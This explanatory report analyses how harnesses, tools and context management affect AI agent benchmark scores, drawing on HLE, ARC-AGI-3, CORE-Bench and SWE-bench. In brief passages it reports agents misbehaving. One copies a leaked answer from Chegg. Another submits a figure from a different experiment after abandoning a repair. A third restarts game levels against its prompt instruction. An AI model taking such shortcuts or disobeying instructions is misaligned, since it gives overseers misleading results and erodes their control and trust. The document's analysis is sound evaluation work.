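| Tongyi DeepResearch | MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 12.2 |

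On HLE, giving Opus 4.8 tools added 8.1 points, and replacing it with Opus 5 added 6.5. Doing both added 14.9 points, about the sum of the two gains. Tools helped Opus 5 about as much as Opus 4.8, so this comparison gives no sign that newer models benefit less from tools, though it covers only two models from one company.

DeepSeek's gain is about twice as large, probably partly because the model answers fewer questions from memory and so has more to look up. *LiveBrowseComp* found the same pattern on BrowseComp, where an earlier DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with them, while MiniMax M2.5 started at 44.5% and gained 28.5. DeepSeek's tools may also have been better or had a larger budget, but DeepSeek did not describe them in detail.

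ArxivMath takes its questions from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. The June 2026 edition has 49 problems, and Anthropic ran each four times. Opus 5 failed 18 of 196 attempts without tools and 17 of 196 with them, so the half-point gain amounts to one more correct answer. A score near 90% leaves little room to improve, but running code or looking something up also seems not to have fixed most of the failures that remained.

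Opus 5 also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools. Three AI models judged all 24 of its solutions (four per problem) correct, and human experts gave full marks to the one solution per problem that they checked. Olympiad problems require proofs but little heavy calculation, so this result shows that the model can reason without tools, but not that it can do heavy calculation without them.

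Anthropic added search and code together in the HLE pairs, so those pairs don't show which tool helped. The medical pairs add only search. They also allow a comparison between search and training, because Alibaba made Tongyi DeepResearch by further training Qwen3-30B-A3B. On MedQA, that training raised the score by 5.4 points with search off, and search then added 2.3. On MedXpertQA, training added 6.7 points and search added 12.2. Search raised the score more on the harder benchmark, where the model got most of the questions wrong without it.

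Many published scores are given only with tools or only without them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model's HLE score with tools, 57.2%, but not without them, so the contribution of the tools is unknown. It also lists Claude Opus 5 at 63.6% with tools, about a point below the figure in Anthropic's system card, so small differences between companies' models shouldn't be given much weight.

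### What a search score measures

Benchmark questions often end up on the web with their answers, and an agent that searches for a phrase from the question may find both. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Tongyi DeepResearch was partway through reasoning about a medical question when it opened a page on Chegg, a study-help site, that contained the answer. It dropped its reasoning and gave the answer from the page. Wang and colleagues call this search-time contamination. Unlike the older problem of test questions in the training data, it can happen with a benchmark that the model never saw in training.

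Benchmark leakage through search can be divided into three degrees. In metadata leakage, the search results include links to pages about the benchmark. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the answer.

Only explicit answers consistently raised accuracy. On MedQA, the agent's tentative answer was correct 8% of the time on the turn when it found an explicit answer and 90% of the time on the next turn. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted turns with no tentative answer as wrong. Links to benchmark pages were associated with higher scores on four of the six benchmarks and lower scores on the other two.

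Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raises scores by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The 4-point figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where they detected no leakage (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add 2 points at most. Some of the remaining difference might be because the questions with leaks were easier.

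On MedMCQA, an older benchmark of medical entrance exam questions, leaks were far more common. The agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions and got 95% of these right. If it would otherwise have gotten 72.5% of them right, its accuracy without search, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 percentage points that search added. This estimate is rough because the leaked questions might be easier or harder than the rest.

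A high leakage rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score was only two points higher with search (99%) than without (97%). Restricting an agent's sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to use curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the MedQA questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

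For its HLE runs with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark, had another Claude model review every transcript, and marked answers wrong if it confirmed that the agent had taken them from such a source. When Anthropic (2026) improved its detection for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. Undetected leaks therefore seem to have little effect, unless the detector misses many. Marking these answers wrong can make a score too low, since the model might have solved some questions unaided.

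A search score can also include what the model knew beforehand. To test for this, *LiveBrowseComp* used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported a correct answer. Six models averaged 26.1% with no search tool, but only 6.2% when they could search and found only irrelevant or misleading pages. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

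*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search to confirm it. More than half of the agents' search queries started from something they had come up with themselves rather than from a page they had read. The experiment was harsher than an ordinary failed search because some of the remaining documents were meant to mislead. It still shows that adding a tool can lower a score, since the models abandoned or replaced answers they would have got right without search.

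On the newer questions, where memory was almost useless, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. (This range comes from the paper's results table; the abstract gives 25 to 40 points.) Human searchers solved about 30% of both sets, which suggests that the new questions were not simply harder to research.

### Fifty calls in a row

A search question may take ten calls, and a long repair job may take hundreds. If a task needs n calls, each call succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, then the chance of success is

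P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each call right 98% of the time would finish only about 36% of tasks that require 50 correct calls (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Google Cloud uses the same arithmetic to argue that business agents need nearly perfect accuracy. In its example, an agent that is right 90% of the time completes two steps in a row only 81% of the time.

This calculation leaves out recovery. Suppose the agent notices a failed call with probability d and tries once more, and the second attempt works with probability r. The chance of getting through one step becomes

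q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

and the chance of completing the task becomes qⁿ. The table uses p = 0.98, n = 50 and r = 0.98, so a second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

| Share of failures noticed | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 89% |
| All | 98% |

Noticing half the failures helps about as much as halving their number, since raising p to 0.99 with no recovery gives a 61% success rate. To reach 98% without recovery, the model could fail only once in 2,500 calls.

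The value of noticing a failure depends on r, and it is optimistic to assume that a retry is as likely to work as a fresh attempt. A retry will probably work if the first call failed because of a temporary network fault, but if the model has misunderstood how the files are structured, it is likely to repeat the mistake. *LiveBrowseComp* found that after a failed search, agents often just reworded the query. For an agent that notices every failure, the chance of finishing falls from 98% to 61% if only half of its retries work.

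Noticing a failure late also makes it worse, because the steps in between build on the error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls this delay "control lag" and defines it as the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the correction reaching the model. It argues that a more capable model causes fewer problems but doesn't improve the response to them, because that response is determined by the harness. This seems too strong, since even when the harness returns an error message promptly, the model still has to read it and choose a different command.

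The formula is too pessimistic for tasks with many exploratory calls, since a search that finds nothing may do no harm. It is too optimistic for tasks where errors can go undetected. For example, a wrong number in a spreadsheet triggers no error message, so the harness and the model may never detect it.

### Whether more tools help

Every added tool gives the model another option and adds a description to the prompt. The tool can also let the model do something it couldn't do before, or replace ten calls with one.

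The best-known case for fewer tools comes from Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* (December 2025). Vercel has an internal agent that answers employees' questions about business data by writing SQL. Its developers had given it specialised tools for jobs such as searching the data catalogue, planning the analysis and checking syntax. They replaced nearly all of these with one tool that runs bash commands, and kept the tool that runs SQL. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the average time per question fell from 275 seconds to 77.

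Those percentages come from five questions, of which the old agent answered four and the new one answered all five. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would still get all five about a third of the time. Vercel also sells several of the products the new version runs on.

The number of tools is uncertain too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes the case as a cut from 15 tools to 2, but Vercel's published code lists 17 before and 2 after, so 15 is the net number removed. The developers also dropped many of their prompt instructions and the code that chose which information to show the model, so any of these changes could have caused the difference in results.

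The new agent had fewer named tools but probably a wider range of actions, because Bash let it run many programs for reading, searching and changing files. Vercel says the approach worked only because its files already documented the data clearly, with consistent names and definitions. It warns that with messy files, the agent would produce bad queries faster.

The speed gain is easier to believe than the rise in accuracy, but the two could be linked, because an agent that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to fail. The old agent took 100 steps on the question it failed, while the new one took 19. If each step has a 98% chance of success and the agent can't recover from errors, it has a 13% chance of completing 100 steps and a 68% chance of completing 19. If removing tools shortens the path to an answer, it could improve accuracy even if the model never confused one tool with another.

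The later test with Braintrust compared different tools on the same questions. In the first round, the SQL agent scored 100%, an agent with only basic tools for searching and reading files scored 63.0%, and the bash agent scored 52.7%. The bash agent used about seven times as many tokens as the SQL agent. It wrote sophisticated commands, so its problem was not a lack of skill with bash. A database can count matching records with one query, while a bash agent has to build the count out of text searches.

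These first-round numbers are not reliable, because the testers later fixed the slow bash tool and corrected five questions with ambiguous or wrong expected answers. Vercel reports that the gap then narrowed considerably. After the fixes, the most reliable agent had both bash and SQL. It often ran a database query and then checked the result by searching the files, which used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone.

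The two Vercel tests seem to give conflicting results on bash, but both end up with the same pair of tools. The business-data agent used bash to read documentation and still used SQL for the calculation. This suggests that what tools let the model do matters more than how many it has. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a coding result consistent with this. Adding one search subagent, a helper that looks through code and reports back, raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points with the rest of the setup unchanged.

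None of these comparisons isolates the number of tools. That would require keeping the useful tools fixed, adding ones the task doesn't need, and measuring how often the model picks the wrong one. The evidence on tool descriptions doesn't isolate their effect either. The same paper lists a roughly tenfold improvement on coding benchmarks after a change to both the context format and the tool definitions, with the model held fixed. If that refers to a success rate, the original rate was at most about 10%, so the model probably failed far more often because of badly formatted requests than because of bad code. Rewriting the descriptions would help much less with a model that already makes valid calls.

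## The program around the model: memory, context and checks

Besides tools, a harness has parts that manage the context, handle errors and end the job. Each part prevents one kind of failure but can cause another.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Failure it prevents | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context selection | Instructions, files, tool results, history | The next prompt | The model lacks a fact it needs | Irrelevant text hides the useful part |
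| Compaction | A long history | A shorter version | The job outgrows the context window | The short version omits a detail that matters later |
| Notes and memory | Facts the model chose to record | The same facts in later prompts | The model works out the same thing twice | A wrong note misleads later steps |
| Retries | A failed attempt and its error | Another attempt | A temporary fault ends the job | The same mistake uses up the budget |
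| Self-checks | A draft answer | Approval or a list of faults | A wrong answer goes out | A bad check rejects good work |
| Helper agents | One part of the task | A short report | Details fill the main context | The report leaves out something important |
| Stopping rules | Time, steps or money used so far | A decision to continue or end | The job runs forever | The job ends just before it succeeds |

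### What stays in the context

Guo and colleagues write the context as C = A(c₁, …, cₙ). Each c is a piece of information, such as an instruction, a document or a tool result, and A is the procedure that selects, shortens and arranges the pieces. The same information can take several forms. For a puzzle on a coloured grid, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects, and records of what changed since the last move. A record of changes is short, but it helps little if the context no longer includes the original grid.

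The simplest policy is to resend the whole history at each step. If each step adds t tokens, the model has processed t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n steps. With 4,000 tokens per step, the history is 160,000 tokens long after 40 steps, but the model has processed about 3.3 million. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the cost, but the text still takes up the same space in the context window.

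When the history reaches the limit, the harness has to remove something. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages, which may include the model's first discoveries about how the task works, and keeps the context nearly full from then on. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter version. If the limit is 175,000 tokens and each compaction shortens the history to 15,000, the context averages about 95,000 tokens, so later calls read on average a little over half as much as they would under truncation. But the short version has to be written before it is clear which details will matter. In a long repair job, it might include that primes.py now runs but omit the one input that still gives a wrong result.

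Notes are text that a model writes for its own later use. A harness can also store them outside the context, such as in a file, and reload them when needed. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills, start helper agents and revise its own prompt during a task.

Reasoning models often produce a long private chain of thought followed by a short reply. If the harness keeps only the reply, the model loses the reasoning behind it and may have to repeat that work at the next step.

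### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The most detailed evidence on these memory features comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

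According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition.

Finishing a level isn't enough for a full score. If a typical good human player needs h moves and the model needs a, the score for a completed level is

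min(1.15, (h/a)²)

in the version that *Schema* (2026) gives. (The foundation's own formula applies the cap before squaring, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

#### The Standard harness

The foundation's paper describes its official tests as using no harness. But a program still has to show the model the grid, pass text from one move to the next and carry out each move, and that program is a harness as the term is used here. ARC Prize now calls it the Standard harness. Its prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The model gets no tools, but it can write notes in its reply. One of GPT-6 Astra's notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P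 is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% under this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most about 42 grids would fit, and games can run for hundreds of moves. The model would therefore lose a rule it had noted early on unless it copied the note into a later reply.

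OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's private reasoning and one that replaces truncation with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Because its earlier reasoning was kept, the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. OpenAI's write-up ends by recommending its own API, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with another OpenAI model.

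#### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the new Provider Adapter, which uses the context features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, the Provider Adapter preserves earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before replying.

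| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (to the nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

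The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

The better harness was also cheaper at every setting. It used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, so this saving doesn't come from avoiding long runs on games that Standard failed. Astra was still expensive, at about $342 per game for its 99.9% run. ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. All 12 runs in the table exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

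The score depends heavily on effort under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can partly make up for it by thinking harder at each move, which a model that still has them doesn't need to do.

The 96.7% score with effort set to "none" is harder to interpret. It beats the best Standard score by 34 points, as the technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But this doesn't show that Astra solved the games without reasoning, because a model can still write out its working in its visible replies. If the setting left little private reasoning to preserve, compaction probably accounts for much of the gain at that level. The two harnesses differ in both compaction and whether they preserve private reasoning, so the results don't show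 how much each contributed. Visible working might also explain why "none" beat "low" under the Standard harness, which carries visible text forward and drops private reasoning.

#### What better models added

TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games even when the harness kept the model's reasoning and compacted its history, so those two settings don't produce a near-perfect score by themselves.

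Scores under the Standard harness also rose quickly. In March 2026 the best was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Later models reached 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% (Astra). In about six months, better models added roughly 62 points under this harness, and changing the harness then added another 36 or 37 for Astra. TNW rightly says that comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as many reports did, mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of a different harness.

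Some of the rise under the Standard harness may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, and saw the model invent a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. Good notes make up for part of what the harness discards, but even Astra's didn't replace all of it.

#### Which harness is the fair one

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to remember. It also believes a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

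ARC Prize's original argument was about harnesses built for particular games. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. A hand-built harness can therefore contain much of the solution, and ARC Prize says these scores partly measure the work of the people who wrote the harness.

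Scores on the public games are especially easy to raise this way. The foundation published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists self-reported public scores of 36.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.5% for Opus 5 in outside harnesses, and 100% for an Nvidia harness. None of these are comparable to the official semi-private scores. ARC Prize's March paper says the semi-private games are harder, but its testing policy says the public ones are.

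The argument against game-specific harnesses does not apply to the Provider Adapter, because keeping reasoning and compacting history are general features that any developer can use, and neither contains hints about the games. The Standard harness also does not put models in the same position as human testers, who had no notepad but could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard score is suited to comparing how different companies' models perform with one interface, but the Provider Adapter score is more relevant for judging what Astra can do in normal use.

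### Retries, checks, helpers and stopping

CORE-Bench tests more ordinary work. An agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper, and in the hardest version it must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark, tested several models and harnesses on it, and examined the logs to see why agents failed.

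One case involved GPT-5.4 and a program that should have reproduced a published accuracy figure. In the Codex harness, the program crashed because a file path was too long. The model found the cause, changed one setting and reran the program successfully. In a harness called CORE-Agent, broken links left the data folder empty. The model searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

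Across all the logs, targeted repairs led to a correct answer 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for discarding the original code and rewriting it. The gap was about the same (96% against 68%) on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code on harder tasks. Targeted repairs are easier when the harness returns the full error message than when it only reports failure, which gives the model no information about the cause.

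Retries can also be penalized. In ARC-AGI-3, restarting a level counts as a move, so it lowers the score. The harness in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) restarts the level automatically after the model loses, and its prompt includes an instruction that the model not restart on its own. The model sometimes restarted anyway. Blocking an unwanted action in code is safer than forbidding it in the prompt.

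#### Checks that use new evidence

Self-checks work best when they bring in information that wasn't part of the original answer. In one CORE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used an image-reading model to read the answer from a chart, and that model gave the wrong group. Claude found the error after recalculating the result in Python, then confirmed the correction with the paper's own software. Astra also checked its work in an ARC-AGI-3 harness that let it run code, writing a program for one maze game to compare its predictions with what happened on the grid.

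Asking a model how sure it is gives much weaker evidence. Nadgir and colleagues reran five OpenAI models in Codex and asked each to rate its confidence after finishing. The models were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. The ratings were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. They tracked the number of failed commands, which was unrelated to whether the final answer was correct. A harness that repeated every job with a low rating would mostly repeat jobs that had already succeeded.

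#### Helper agents

A helper agent works in its own context and returns a short report, so the main model doesn't have to read everything the helper read. This separation can also hurt, because the helper starts with only the information the main model gives it. Nadgir and colleagues varied how many helpers GPT-5.4 could run at once in Codex. It solved 37 of 39 tasks with no helpers, and 37, 38, 36 and 38 with limits of one, three, six and nine. On 19 tasks from other scientific fields, it solved 17 with no helpers, and 18, 17, 16 and 16 with the same limits. These results show that adding helpers doesn't reliably improve performance, but they don't rule out a benefit on larger jobs, because there was little room for improvement on either set.

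#### When to stop

Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures, including 17 timeouts and 7 in which the agent gave up without an answer. In one timeout, Opus 4.6 had already computed the correct result in Claude Code, but the 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected it. That run gets the same score as one in which the agent never got the program to run. But most of the timeouts involved repeated failed repairs, where more time might not have helped.

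Stopping too early is also a problem. The same GPT-5.1 model was about 40% more accurate in one version of Codex than it was after a routine update, when it ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output. Nadgir and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the shorter runs suggest that the model was finishing before it had done enough.

ARC-AGI-3 stops a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as a human would. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that this barely affects scores, because a level that takes that many moves earns only 4%. That is true for the level itself, but players must complete levels in order. If the cutoff ends the game, a model that is slow to learn an early rule also loses its chance at the later levels, which count for more.

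### One Claude model on CORE-Bench

In late 2025, a Princeton-led team that compares models in standard harnesses reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, where it scored 78%. After the team corrected the grading, the score rose to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes both the change of harness and the corrected grading.

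The percentages correspond to 19 of 45 tasks in the team's CORE-Agent harness, 35 of 45 in Claude Code, and 42 of 44 after the corrections. Some correct answers had failed because of tiny rounding differences or questions with more than one valid reading. The team also removed a task that depended on a dataset no longer online. Of the 53-point rise, about 36 points came with the new harness and 18 with the corrections.

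This split is slightly unfair to CORE-Agent, because its score on the team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, still uses the old grading. The team changed eight grades in the Claude Code run. Regrading the same eight tasks for CORE-Agent would raise its score to at most 27 of 44, or 61%, which would still leave a gap of at least 34 points between the harnesses.

The gap was much smaller in the later study by Nadgir and colleagues, who checked the benchmark more thoroughly. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could answer through a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in the files. Four tasks had both problems. They removed 16 tasks, edited others and added 10 to produce a 39-task version called v1.1.

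| Model | Version of CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Original | 33.3 | 46.7 | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 44.4 | 62.2 | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 42.2 | 77.8 | +35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | v1.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 | +7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | v1.1 | 100.0 | 92.3 | −7.7 |

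With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent fell from 16 tasks to 3, and a lead of 3 could easily be chance. Corrected grading can't be the only reason for the drop, because the tasks also changed. The time limits in v1.1 favoured CORE-Agent, which had five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures in v1.1 were timeouts, so the limit may explain why it fell behind with Opus 4.6. On the other hand, Opus 4.5 used its reasoning feature in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent.

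The Princeton team had suggested two explanations for the original gap. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent is evidence against the second explanation as a general rule.

Some large harness effects remained after the grading was corrected. On v1.1, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning solved 37 of 39 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent. The logs show that part of the reason was how the model got its answers. It looked at a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it nearly always used the program's text output. Reading a chart was reliable when the paper's code had run cleanly, but the agent was right only about half the time when it had abandoned the code and fallen back on a chart.

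A model can also get the same score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues tried. Some of that variation is luck, since the model would also solve more tasks with three attempts in a single harness than with one attempt.

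More elaborate harnesses don't help every model. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), moving from a harness called Terminus-2 to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 42.7% to 69.3%, but lowered the score of the much smaller GPT-5-nano from 10.5% to 5.2%.

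## Dividing benchmark scores between model and harness

Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex helped GPT-5.4 and hurt GPT-5-nano, so no single number describes how much better Codex is. To compare the effects of harnesses and models, researchers run several models in several harnesses and calculate how much of the variance in scores comes from each. The results so far conflict. In one experiment, changing the harness produced about eight times as much variance as changing the model, while in another, the model accounted for nearly five times as much as the harness.

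### Main effects and interaction

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the Princeton-led project behind the CORE-Bench rankings, also tested models on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug-repair tasks. It used SWE-Agent, a harness for working on code repositories, and HAL Generalist, a harness for many kinds of task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites these results for two of the models:

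| Score (%) | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

Each model scores 34 points lower in HAL Generalist than in the other harness, a difference of 17 of the 50 tasks. The gap between the models is 22 points in either harness.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Harness variance (HV) is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses. Sonnet 4.5 averages 51, and its two scores are each 17 points from that average, so its harness variance is 17² = 289 squared points. Model variance (MV) is the variance across models within one harness, which here is 11² = 121 squared points. Because variance squares the distances, the ratio HV/MV is 2.4, although the harness effect is only about 1.5 times the model effect in ordinary points.

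Any such table can be written as a sum:

B(m, h) = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

Here μ is the average of the whole table, α_m is model m's average minus μ, and β_h is harness h's average minus μ. α_m and β_h are called main effects. The interaction, γ_mh, is the part of the score that μ and the main effects leave unexplained. For Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent, μ and the main effects add up to 40 + 11 + 17 = 68, which is its score, so the interaction is zero. HAL also tested o4-mini, which lost nearly 48 points when moved from SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist. The other two models lost less, so adding o4-mini to the table would create an interaction.

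*MedicalHarness* proves how the averages of HV and MV relate to these terms:

average HV = Var(β) + Var(γ)

average MV = Var(α) + Var(γ)

The interaction adds the same amount to both averages, so only the main effects decide which is larger. A large interaction pulls their ratio toward 1. It can also cause a ranking reversal, in which two models swap places because a harness helps one much more than the other. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 kept their order despite losing 34 points each, so a large harness effect doesn't imply a reversal.

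### The Binding Constraint Thesis

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, harness variance often matches or exceeds model variance. It calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis. It reasons that a model has access only to what the harness puts in its context, so even a better model can't use information the harness has discarded.

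Some of the paper's evidence comes from public leaderboards. In SEAL, a standard harness for SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from SEAL to Claude Code, almost twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six. This comparison makes differences between models look small relative to the harness's effect, because selecting only the top models narrows the range of scores. The paper also acknowledges that different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so we can't tell from the public results which part of a harness made the difference.

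Its own experiment controls for more of this. It ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three versions of one harness, with at most 50 steps per task.

- The minimal version resent the whole history, passed on raw error messages, never retried a failed tool call and accepted empty answers.
- The improved version summarised older steps, searched them for relevant passages, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retried after temporary faults.
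- The full version also had the model check itself at each step, looked for repeated actions and contradictions, and could return to an earlier saved state.

Each score below is the average of two runs.

| Score (%) | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
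| Harness variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and its three scores lie 5.7, 1.7 and 7.3 points from that average. The mean squared distance is 29.56. Averaging this figure over the models gives a harness variance of 18.48, and averaging over the harnesses gives a model variance of 2.37. The ratio of the two variances is 7.8. Its square root is about 2.8, so the typical difference between harnesses was about 2.8 times that between models.

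Separating the main effects makes the result more lopsided. The harness averages are 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2, with a variance of about 16.7. The model averages are 58.2, 59.0 and 57.2, with a variance of about 0.6. The remaining 1.8 comes from the interaction between model and harness. In this grid the harness accounts for 88% of the variance, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

The logs suggest why the better versions scored higher. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke passing tests. The improved harness kept them more focused and roughly halved GPT-5.4's token use, from 18.9 million to 9.7 million. The checks in the full version caught false progress, such as a test command that had run no tests.

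### How the design shaped the ratio

The experiment's designers picked the three models for being close, with coding scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 on the leaderboard they consulted. An experiment with nearly equal models is almost bound to find little model variance. The thesis explicitly covers only comparable models, but this restriction makes it much less surprising, because it comes close to claiming that harnesses matter more when models are about equally good. That is useful for choosing among the current leaders, but not for deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model. The paper concedes that it has no way to judge whether models are comparable without relying on a harness.

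The minimal harness also widens the range, though few developers would choose a harness that never retries after a network fault and accepts an empty answer to a repair task. Without the minimal version, the average harness variance falls to 9.0 and the ratio to about 3.3. The full version still beat the improved one by 5.2 points on average, but most of that difference came from GLM-5.1, which gained 9 points, while Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5.

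#### The six reversals

The paper counts a ranking reversal whenever two models switch order between two harnesses. Across every pair of models and every pair of harnesses, this happened in six of nine comparisons. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 in the minimal and improved harnesses but lost to it in the full one.

Six reversals is the maximum for three models and three harnesses. Any two models must keep the same order in at least two of the harnesses, so each pair of models can contribute at most two reversals. Even so, the count is weak evidence of a real interaction between model and harness. If each harness ranked the models at random, all six reversals would still occur 47% of the time.

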